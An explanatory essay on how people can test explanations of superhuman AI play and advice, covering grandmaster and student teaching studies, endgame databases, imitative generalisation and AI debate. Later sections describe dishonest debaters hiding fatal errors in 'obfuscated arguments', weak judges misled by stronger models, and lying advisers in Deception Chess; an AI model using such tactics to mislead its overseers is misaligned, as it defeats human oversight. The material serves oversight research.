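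The control makes this good evidence that the prototypes have something learnable in common. But the student received positions and probabilities, not an explanation in words, so the test can't support any particular description of the concept. The test also scores the student by how often it agrees with the teacher, even where the teacher is wrong. If KataGo taught a student network to handle the ring positions that expose KataGo's blind spot, the student would learn to leave the ring undefended, and its agreement with KataGo would rise as its play got worse.

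### The grandmaster study

Schut and colleagues then taught four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first chose moves in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report the scores as percentages and say each player saw 36 or 48 puzzles over the three phases, which implies 12 or 16 per phase. The counts in the table's last column are inferred from these figures, as is the bottom row.

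| Grandmaster | Before | After | Inferred number correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5, of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7, of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5, of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7, of 16 |
| All | 25% | 46% | 13, then 24, of 52 |

The answers weren't independent, because each player answered many puzzles and several puzzles shared a concept. Treating them as independent gives the gain of 21 percentage points a 95% interval of about 3 to 39 points. Treating each player's improvement as a single observation gives an average gain of 22 points, with an interval from −1 to 46. All four players improved, which would happen by chance one time in 16 if each was equally likely to get better or worse. Agreement with AlphaZero probably did rise after the lesson, but the size of the rise is very uncertain.

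One player studied a concept that involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. The player solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of the four afterwards. In one of these, White moves a bishop to b3, which forces a black rook to keep defending a pawn, before starting to play on the other side of the board.

Another concept involved giving up material to gain space. Before the lesson, a player correctly chose to push a pawn to g4 but missed AlphaZero's follow-up, a queen move to g2. After the lesson, in a different position, the same player rejected AlphaZero's pawn push to a4 because Black could reply with a rook move to try to keep the extra material. By AlphaZero's evaluation, the rook was badly placed there. The player received full credit for g4, despite only partly understanding it, and none for the reasoning about a4.

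### What the grandmasters' gain could mean

The grandmasters may have learned new and correct ideas about chess, but three other causes could have produced the same scores.

The final puzzles may have been easier than the earlier ones. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied, and no comparison group attempted them without the lesson.

The grandmasters may also have learned how the test worked. In the puzzles, AlphaZero often chose a different move from the one that looked natural. After a dozen of these, a strong player might start to distrust the first move that came to mind, which would raise the score even if the player hadn't understood the concepts.

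Finally, the grandmasters may have become better at predicting AlphaZero without improving at chess. AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, so copying it would usually improve a grandmaster's moves. But in some positions several moves are equally good, and only one was marked correct. In disputed positions, using AlphaZero's answers also assumes that AlphaZero is right, which is part of what the experts may be questioning.

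The marking may also have hidden some learning. The grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but then chose another. Schut and colleagues suggest that the grandmasters fell back on familiar strategies.

Someone could reduce the uncertainty without a new experiment by using Stockfish to measure how much each answer worsened the player's position. If the grandmasters' final answers lost less on average than their earlier ones, even where they differed from AlphaZero's, the case for real learning would be stronger. This check would not make up for the lack of a control group.

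The grandmasters, like the machine student, learned from examples. They saw positions and lines of play but not the descriptions the researchers wrote afterwards, such as "dynamic piece manoeuvres that span the board". Their gain is therefore some evidence that the concepts can be learned, but very little that the descriptions are sound.

### Students of the endgame databases

Using the same system as teacher and examiner is a problem only if the system can be wrong. An endgame database can't be wrong, so solved endings are a good place to run teaching studies.

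Michie's group took advantage of this in the 1980s. The database had shown that two bishops generally beat a knight. John Roycroft, the endgame specialist who had doubted the old verdict, then studied the ending and later took a test on it. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) reports that he could not master the whole ending but achieved "at least partial mastery".

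Partial mastery can mean different things, so for a study to be convincing, researchers have to choose the main measure before they see the results. A student might win no more positions than before but win them in fewer moves. That would still be useful with two bishops against a knight, because a slow win can end in a draw under the 50-move rule.

A database supplies correct moves but doesn't explain them. Michie and Hayes-Michie ran into this problem with an even harder ending, two bishops against a queen. They sent 13 grandmasters one of the longest winning lines from the database and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers not to publish their comments.

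Guid and colleagues (2009) tried to close this gap for king, bishop and knight against king, an ending that many good players find difficult. They turned the database for this ending into teaching rules using argument-based machine learning, in which an expert explains why particular examples have the answers they do and the program uses those reasons as it learns. A player can remember a short list of goals, such as driving the lone king towards the correct corner, but not the best move in every position.

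Readable rules meet Michie's strong criterion, but Muggleton and colleagues point out that argument-based learning doesn't meet his ultra-strong one by itself, because it doesn't guarantee that people will understand the result. Researchers could easily test the bishop-and-knight rules by giving them to half of a group of club players, letting the other half practise against the database for the same time, and counting how many in each half then win within 50 moves. Perfect play never needs more than 33 moves, which leaves some room for inaccuracy.

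### Descriptions that fail when the opponent departs from the main line

Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, tested explanations in words against a condition with no explanation. They took 30 puzzles and their solutions from a children's chess book. OpenAI's o3 model wrote a second set of descriptions, based on Stockfish's best moves and Stockfish's answers to the opponent's three best replies at each turn. Thirty university students played ten puzzles with no description, ten with the book's and ten with the model's. Cui and colleagues rotated the conditions so that each puzzle appeared equally often in all three.

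Cui and colleagues calculated two scores for the answers, both based on Stockfish's evaluation of the final position, converted to a chance of winning. The simpler score assumed the opponent always played the engine's preferred reply (the main line). The stricter score considered up to three good replies at each turn and followed the one the student handled worst.

The stricter score approximates exploitability, which is how badly a strategy does against the opponent best able to punish it. Always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors breaks even on average against someone who chooses at random, but loses every time to someone who always plays paper. Testing only the main line in chess could miss a similar weakness.

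| Description | Main line | Worst of up to three replies | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.437 | 0.015 |
| From the book | 0.573 | 0.531 | 0.042 |
| Written by o3 | 0.604 | 0.513 | 0.091 |
| Perfect play | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0 |

The model's descriptions and the book's both helped under both scores. The model's helped more on the main line, but the book's helped more against awkward replies.

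One of the puzzles suggests why. White's queen captures a knight on d5. If Black's queen recaptures, a white knight moves to c7 and attacks both the king and queen, so White wins the queen back. The book explains this in one sentence. The model's description lists what to do against several replies and wrongly calls the knight on d5 a pawn.

Cui and colleagues suggest that the model's descriptions convey the main line well but the other variations less well. The material the model worked from did include the other replies. A likely reason is that a student who knows the idea of the fork can look for it again after an unexpected reply, while a student with a list of moves has to find the right entry and trust it. However, naming an idea isn't always enough. When o3 itself played a separate set of puzzles, it scored about the same with only the names of the relevant themes (0.611) as it did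 without help (0.622).

The reversal could still be due to chance. The students' scores had standard deviations of about 0.12 to 0.13. If we ignore that the same students played in every condition, the standard error of a difference between two averages is about 0.03. The two kinds of description differ by 0.031 on the main line and 0.018 against awkward replies, so neither gap is reliable. Players with low, medium and high ratings all did better against awkward replies with the book's descriptions, which is some evidence of a real effect. The gains over having no description are larger, between 0.08 and 0.15, and much less likely to be due to chance.

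When o3 played the same puzzles as the students, it did better with the model's descriptions under both scores, so a language model may be a poor substitute for human students. Schut and colleagues' filter may have the same problem, since a concept that an earlier version of AlphaZero learns easily may be hard for a person.

The study does not measure everything Michie's criterion requires. Students read a description of a puzzle and then played that same puzzle, so only the unexpected replies tested whether they could go beyond the text. Stockfish also supplied the strategy and marked the results. This matters little for beginners' tactics, which engines judge very reliably, but it would matter for an explanation of a fortress, which they judge less reliably.

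### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have had years to learn from superhuman programs. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) compared more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021 with the choices of a superhuman Go program. After such programs appeared, the professionals' decisions improved significantly. They also played previously unrecorded moves more often, and those moves became associated with better decisions.

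This is a far larger sample than any teaching experiment could provide, and it comes from real competition. But the judge was a program like those the players had been studying. Players who copied a program's habits would get higher marks from a similar program, whether or not the habits were good. For example, if professionals had picked up KataGo's habit of ignoring rings, a program with the same flaw would not have marked them down.

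Game results can't show whether the profession as a whole has improved, because professionals mostly play each other and their average win rate stays at about 50% however much they improve. Comparing players who began using the programs at different times would help. If early users started beating opponents who had previously been their equals, and the advantage shrank once those opponents had the programs too, that would be evidence of improvement that doesn't depend on an AI judge.

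Even then, the result would show only that people can learn from superhuman play, not which explanations of that play are sound. The professionals could see the programs' preferred moves and estimated chances of winning, and they worked out many of the reasons themselves.

### A stronger design

To test a disputed explanation, a teaching study needs at least three groups of students who see the same examples and correct moves for the same length of time. One group also gets the disputed explanation. Another gets no explanation, as Michie's criterion requires. The third gets a fluent explanation, as long as the disputed one, that the researchers know is false, perhaps because an oracle has refuted it. This group shows how much students gain from the attention and confidence that any convincing text might give them.

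The test should include positions where the model's usual move is wrong according to the lesson. If the lesson of Qc1 is to regroup when the kingside attack fails, some positions should look similar but have an attack that works. Students who have only noticed that AlphaZero often moves its queen away will get these wrong.

Positions where the model breaks the rule are even more informative. Suppose an explanation of KataGo's play includes the rule that a large group is safe only if it can avoid capture, and students who learn this rule defend the ring-shaped groups that KataGo fails to defend. If they then win, they can't have succeeded by imitating KataGo.

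The grading has to be independent of both the model and the explanation. An exact oracle is best where one exists. Otherwise, an engine with a different design could score each answer by how much worse it is than the best move, so that equally good moves get equal credit, and strong players could play out a sample of the positions. The graders should not know which group a student was in.

The pattern of results then narrows down the cause:

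| Result | Most likely reason |
|---|---|
| The group with the disputed explanation does best, including on exceptions | The explanation conveys something true |
| Both groups with explanations beat the group without one by the same amount | Attention or confidence, not the content |
| All three groups improve equally | Practice, or the examples themselves |
| The group with the disputed explanation does best on usual cases and worst on exceptions | The students learned a habit of the model's |
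| No group improves | The lesson failed or the test was too hard |

Even the result in the first row wouldn't prove that every sentence of the explanation is true. Students might benefit from one true part and ignore the rest. Removing one claim at a time and repeating the test would show which claims help them.

A study like this needs more people than the four grandmasters Schut and colleagues had. The sample-size calculation used for randomised trials gives about 163 independent answers per group to distinguish a success rate of 45% from one of 30%. Answers from the same student are usually correlated, which raises the number needed. If each student answers 12 puzzles and the correlation between a student's answers is 0.1, the requirement rises by a factor of 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1, to about 342 answers, or 29 students per group. Three groups would need 87 students, which is realistic for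 strong club players but not for players at the grandmasters' level.

With so few top players, researchers could randomise the concepts instead. Each grandmaster would learn a random half of the concepts and take a test on all of them. A general improvement, such as learning to distrust obvious moves, should raise the scores on both halves, so only knowledge specific to the lessons would make the scores differ. Each player would act as their own control, though a sample of four would still limit how widely the result applied.

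### When students learn nothing

A sound explanation can fail to teach anyone. The three-move rule in the Island Game was correct, and people played worse after seeing it.

*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) traces the cognitive window back to Michie's idea of a "human window", which contains the programs that balance how much a person has to remember against how much they have to calculate. An explanation outside the window may be true but useless to a student. For example, an endgame database needs almost no calculation, but nobody could memorise it. The rules of chess are short, but working out the best move from them takes more calculation than anyone can do.

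The measured gain also depends on who the students are. In the 2025 comparison, the experts' explanations helped only the learners who had started with higher scores, so a test on beginners alone would have missed the benefit. Expert students can fall back on what they already know, as the grandmasters did after considering AlphaZero's move. The grandmasters also had limited time for each puzzle, and Schut and colleagues think that more time might have produced deeper insights.

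A small study can also easily miss a real effect. Suppose a lesson raises the true success rate from 25% to 40%. With 52 answers before the lesson and 52 after, as in the grandmaster study, the chance of a statistically significant result is less than 40%, even if the answers are independent.

An invented example shows how detecting a gain can be stronger evidence for an explanation than detecting none is against it. Suppose that a study detects a gain for 40% of sound explanations and 10% of unsound ones, and that an explanation is initially as likely to be sound as unsound. If the study detects a gain, the chance that the explanation is sound rises from 50% to 80%. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to 40%.

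A student's failure to learn an explanation is more informative when researchers have already shown that the same students can learn a different explanation of similar length and difficulty from the same kind of lesson. Researchers can also divide a complex explanation into smaller lessons and teach the simplest parts first, as Ai and colleagues suggest. Even then, students may be unable to learn some superhuman play. The database can be right that the 66-move win with two bishops exists even if nobody can learn it.

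## Disputes with no oracle or outcome to consult

Suppose an AI system advises a coastal city to move people gradually out of a low-lying district instead of building a sea wall. Its explanation is that over the next 60 years the wall would cause more losses than it prevents. The city's engineers reject this reasoning. No database or search program covers the city's future, the city can't try both plans, and the result will come too late to inform the decision.

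Even the outcome might not settle the dispute. If the chance of a severe flood is 1% each year, the chance of none in 60 years is about 55% (0.99⁶⁰). If none came, a flood wall would look like a waste of money even if building it had been sensible.

We also can't be sure that the system is superhuman at this task. We call AlphaZero superhuman because it won games, but no system has a track record of 60-year plans. The city can still examine the explanation, perhaps with help from other AI systems.

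### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2022) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the recommended answer. In their main example, an AI system recommends a path to the exit of a maze and draws it. Following a path is much easier than finding one, so people can accept the path if it reaches the exit and solve the maze themselves if it runs through a wall.

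When a person can check whether a system's answer is right, even a weak system can help a much better decision-maker. In one of Fok and Weld's calculations, a system identifies images correctly only 10% of the time, and a person who is right 80% of the time alone can always tell when the system is right. Together they are right 82% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

Most explanations don't allow such a check. For example, a list of the features that most influenced a prediction describes how the model reached it but doesn't show whether the prediction is correct. Fok and Weld list 29 results from studies of people making decisions with AI advice. In five of them, which included maze and trivia tasks, explanations that people could use to verify the answer helped the person and the system together do better than either alone. In three others, the two together also did better than either alone,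 but they did so even when people saw only the system's recommendation and confidence.

This pattern fits the theory but doesn't test it rigorously. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, and the tasks differ in other ways. For example, whether a defendant will reoffend depends partly on chance, which limits how much any explanation can help.

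An explanation can also be useful without verifying an answer. The rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia didn't let doctors verify any patient's prediction, but it showed them that the model was unsafe. Fok and Weld accept that explanations can expose serious flaws and help developers find faults. Their claim is about individual decisions, where they think such obvious signs of error are rare because the explanations for wrong answers are often believable.

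The city's engineers could check some of the system's claims, such as when the wall would need raising. They would find it harder to check that moving people is the best plan. Fok and Weld describe a similar problem with a maze that has three exits. The system marks the nearest exit and draws the path to it, but nobody can confirm the answer without knowing how far the other two are. They expect that drawing the shortest path to every exit would help, though people would still have to trust that each path is the shortest. The city should likewise ask for the best version of each plan, not just a detailed case for one.

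Fok and Weld also draw on psychological research into how groups solve problems. A member with the right answer can persuade the rest only if they know enough to recognise that it is correct. Human experts judging a superhuman policy may not know enough to do this.

### Searching for claims that people can use

A system may know things that people don't because it has learned from far more data than anyone could read. Paul Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, suggests searching for a written body of claims that would give people the same knowledge. The approach, also known as imitative generalisation, has five steps:

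1. Propose a body of claims, Z. It might contain background facts, rules for forecasting and estimates of important quantities.
2. Ask people how plausible Z is, before they see how well it fits the data.
3. Ask people to assume that Z is true and predict past cases whose results are known.
4. Revise Z to make it both more plausible and better at helping people predict those cases.
5. Have people use the best Z to predict a random sample of new cases, and train a network to imitate their predictions on the rest.

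The search tries to maximise

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z).

Prior(Z) is the probability people assign to Z in step 2. The sum covers the past cases, and P(y | x, Z) is the probability a person would assign to the actual result y in case x if they assumed Z. The search needs far too many of these judgements for people to make them all, so networks trained to imitate people make most of them.

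People use Z to extrapolate from the old cases to the new ones. The final network then learns from a random sample of the new cases, so it doesn't have to make that extrapolation itself.

In an invented example, ten towns built sea walls long ago. Flood losses later rose in the five east-coast towns, where the land behind the wall was cheap, and fell in the five west-coast towns, where it was expensive. The table compares four possible versions of Z, using natural logarithms.

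| Claims (Z) | Prior | Probability given to the actual results | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap land attracts building behind the wall, so losses rise | 20% | 90% in all ten towns | −2.7 |
| Losses rise on the east coast | 1% | 90% in all ten towns | −5.7 |
| A list of the ten towns and their results | 0.001% | 100% in all ten towns | −11.5 |
| Walls reduce losses everywhere | 50% | 90% in five towns, 10% in five | −12.7 |

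Both claims fit the ten past cases equally well, so the claim about cheap land wins over the claim about the east coast only because people find it 20 times as plausible. The city's low-lying district has cheap land but is on the west coast, so the winning claim predicts that a wall would increase losses, and the other claim predicts the opposite.

If the coast were what mattered, for a reason nobody had thought of, the method would give the city the wrong answer. Human judgement about what is plausible protects against silly patterns, but it also favours the experts' prejudices wherever the data don't settle the question. More varied data would help. If losses had fallen in two past west-coast towns with cheap land, each town would favour the coast claim by 9 to 1, or 81 to 1 together, enough to outweigh the 20 to 1 against it.

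Finding a good Z may also be much harder than training a network on the data directly. A few pages are unlikely to contain everything a network could learn from billions of examples, so Christiano considers a Z as long as a library, which people would need AI help to consult. He later suggested in a comment on the essay that a competitive Z would have to look "quite a lot like the weights of a neural network", which people can't read. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano, as saying that the direction seemed right but that they had no version that seemed likely to work.

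The final network could also make rare but disastrous mistakes. Suppose it learns from 1,000 sampled cases, then predicts 10,000 others, and gives a catastrophic answer in one of every 10,000 cases on average. A check on 1,000 cases would have only about a 10% chance of catching such an answer, but there is about a 63% chance of at least one among the 10,000 predictions. Christiano agreed with commenters that the method guarantees only good average quality.

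People can apply Z themselves to a single decision like the city's, so they don't need the imitating network. The result then depends entirely on whether claims that worked for past towns also hold for this one.

### Narrowing the dispute to one claim

Christiano's essay suggests using debate to help people use a Z that is too long to read. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) had proposed the basic method two years earlier. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a person judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In a dispute with experts, one system could defend the explanation while the other argued the experts' side.

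The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. In a recursive debate, one debater splits a claim into smaller ones, the other picks one to dispute, and they repeat this with the disputed claim. If they halve an argument of a million steps each time, they reach a single step after about 20 rounds. The debaters might begin with the total cost of the sea wall, move on to repairs, and end up disagreeing about whether a particular repair record concerns the right type of wall. The judge can then look at the record. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this shortcut is necessary because an argument short enough for an AI system to check may be impossibly long in a form that people can check.

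In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem from experiments with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an "obfuscated argument" and had no solution.

For example, suppose two debaters are given a very large number that is the product of two different primes. A quick test shows both debaters that it isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater says that it is prime, divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. The honest debater knows that exactly one of these ten claims is false but can't tell which, because there is no known fast way to factor such a number. If the honest debater guesses, they will probably challenge a true claim and lose.

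Experts can also be right that there is an error without being able to locate it. For example, an engineer may know from experience that the system's total for the wall is too high, without being able to say which of 10,000 cost items is wrong.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest debater doesn't have to find the error. One debater, the prover, defends the claim, while the other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities.

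1. The prover splits the claim into a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator says how likely each combination of true and false claims is.
3. The prover picks one of the smaller claims and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

In the last round, the prover's reward is

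s × (v − p),

where p is the estimator's probability for the final claim, and v is 1 if the person judges it true and 0 if not. The prover chooses s, which is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Earlier rounds work similarly, but compare the estimator's probabilities from one round to the next.

In the prime number example, the estimator can output that exactly one of the ten claims is false, so the number is not prime, and that each claim has a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a claim at random and challenges 90% as too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. To do better, the prover would need some information about where the factor is.

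Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can, on average, defend itself in this way without using vastly more computation than the prover. But the computation needed grows by a factor of more than eight for each smaller claim added to a round, so the prover has to split its argument into only a few parts at a time.

The method must also let honest provers win, which requires stronger assumptions. An honest prover must be able to answer every smaller claim that could come up, and people must judge the final claims correctly. The argument must also be "stable", meaning that slight doubts about the smaller claims don't add up to serious doubt about the conclusion. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion's probability of being wrong must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ should be small.

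Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. The majority would disappear only if critical flaws affected at least a quarter of the supportive studies, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all 100 of its steps to be right, ρ is 100, and a 1% doubt about each step could leave no confidence in it. "White's kingside attack fails" is fragile in this way, because every attacking try has to fail.

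A true claim will lose if the prover can support it only with an unstable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their rules can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the arguments are unstable. Under these rules, an explanation that wins consistently has good support, but one that loses may still be sound.

These results describe what well-trained debaters would do if the assumptions held. They don't show that training would produce such debaters or that real disputes have stable arguments. Three of the researchers later corrected an error in the main theorem's definition of stability.

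### Weaker judges and stronger advisers

Researchers can test these methods by asking people or weaker AI systems to judge questions whose answers are known. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) did this with 507 people and several language models. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Judges chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who might be defending either statement.

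| Judge | Advice | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Individual people | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement among individuals was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but their final accuracy was low. The percentages imply that 92 people read debates and 53 of them ended with the right answer. A 95% interval for that result runs from about 47% to 68%, so they may have been no better than guessing. They also started below 50%, so if the debate had only made them doubt their beliefs and guess, their accuracy would have risen to about 50%, roughly half of the improvement.

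Confidence was more informative. In a larger sample that included people who later discussed the debate in groups, judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, but only about 28% of judgements were that confident. Discussion didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% in the human groups after the debate and 62.2% after they had talked it over.

An expert who has already rejected an explanation may be a poor judge of a debate about it. Carro and colleagues told some AI judges to begin with a true or a false general belief about the topic. Among copies of Claude Sonnet 4, debate tended to strengthen the belief they started with. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after the debate for copies with the false belief, and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% for those with the true belief. Debate did more to correct Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy with a false belief rose from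 3.5% to 20.2%.

Choosing several judges who think alike is also risky. In panels of seven copies of the same model, outnumbered judges who were right gave up the correct answer 16.5% of the time, while outnumbered judges who were wrong adopted it only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, these rates were 11.1% and 27.8%, respectively.

Carro and colleagues' review of earlier experiments suggests that debate is most likely to work when the debaters can quote from a text that the judge can't see. Without such an advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting judges answer alone. A superhuman policy may contain a great deal of knowledge that can't be quoted in this way.

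Cooperation may suit some judges better than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had AI advisers resolve their disagreements step by step. Compared with debate, this improved results by an average of 6.3% for the weakest judge but worsened them by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger judges. Advisers who share a blind spot could still agree on the wrong answer.

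### Two games with dishonest advisers

*Deception Chess*, a small experiment on the forum LessWrong, tested whether a weak chess player could benefit from stronger advisers when most of them were lying. In each game, the player faced a computer and had three advisers, one honest and two secretly trying to make the player lose.

In the first game, the player won but guessed wrong about the advisers, giving one of the liars a 70% probability of being the honest one. The player had mostly ignored the question of whom to trust and judged each suggested move separately.

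But the liars were not very good at lying. One had planned to gain the player's trust with good advice and betray it later, but the computer played so badly that the game ended too soon. At move 21, the honest adviser recommended moving the queen to d5. The same liar made up a worry that the queen might get trapped there, and the player chose another move. Computer analysis later showed that the worry was justified, so the lie saved the player from a serious mistake.

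The second game had the opposite result. The player was a beginner, and the advisers were much stronger. Short of time, the player made a capture that one of the lying advisers recommended and the honest adviser called a terrible blunder, and went on to lose. The player said afterwards that they had been sure the honest adviser was lying.

The organiser ran only these two games, so they can't show how often honest advice wins. But they do show that identifying the honest adviser and making good decisions are different skills. The first player made good decisions without identifying the honest adviser, while the second identified the honest adviser but mostly failed to make good decisions.

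### From known answers to unknown ones

Success in such tests would be a good reason to trust a method on similar questions, but the city's question differs from the tested ones in important ways.

How well supervision works may depend on the gap in ability between the judge and the advisers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ways of supervising a stronger system in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but success fell in every game as the gap grew. Results from a small gap may therefore overstate how well supervision works across a large one.

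The questions in these tests also have known answers, so a debater can often point to a decisive fact. A debate about the sea wall might quickly narrow the dispute to whether future councils would allow building behind it. The judge would then know exactly what the two sides disagree about but couldn't check who was right. Another debate might end with a disagreement about how much today's residents should sacrifice to spare later ones, a question of values that no prediction could settle.

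Proofs that a method works in simple cases have the same limitation. Jessica, a contributor to a Columbia University statistics blog, reports that the computer scientist Ulrike Luxburg made this point in a talk about SHAP, a method for crediting predictions to input features. SHAP provably describes some models correctly, including those in which each feature contributes separately. But people can understand those models without SHAP, and the guarantee is little evidence that it correctly describes deep networks in which many features interact.

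The city could make the test more like the real question by using old decisions. It could collect coastal plans from the 1960s, give the debaters only the information available then, and see whether judges favour the plans that turned out better. It would need about 85 such decisions to distinguish judges who are right 65% of the time from judges who are guessing. The AI systems would also have to not know what happened, which is hard to ensure if they learned from modern text. Repeating the test with less knowledgeable judges would show how quickly accuracy falls as the gap in knowledge between judges and debaters widens.

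The city could also ask the system and the engineers to predict outcomes that will be known sooner, such as repair costs and new construction in the district over the next five years. Comparing those predictions with what happens would be a small held-out outcome test, but it wouldn't help if the two sides agree about the first five years and disagree only about the remaining 55.
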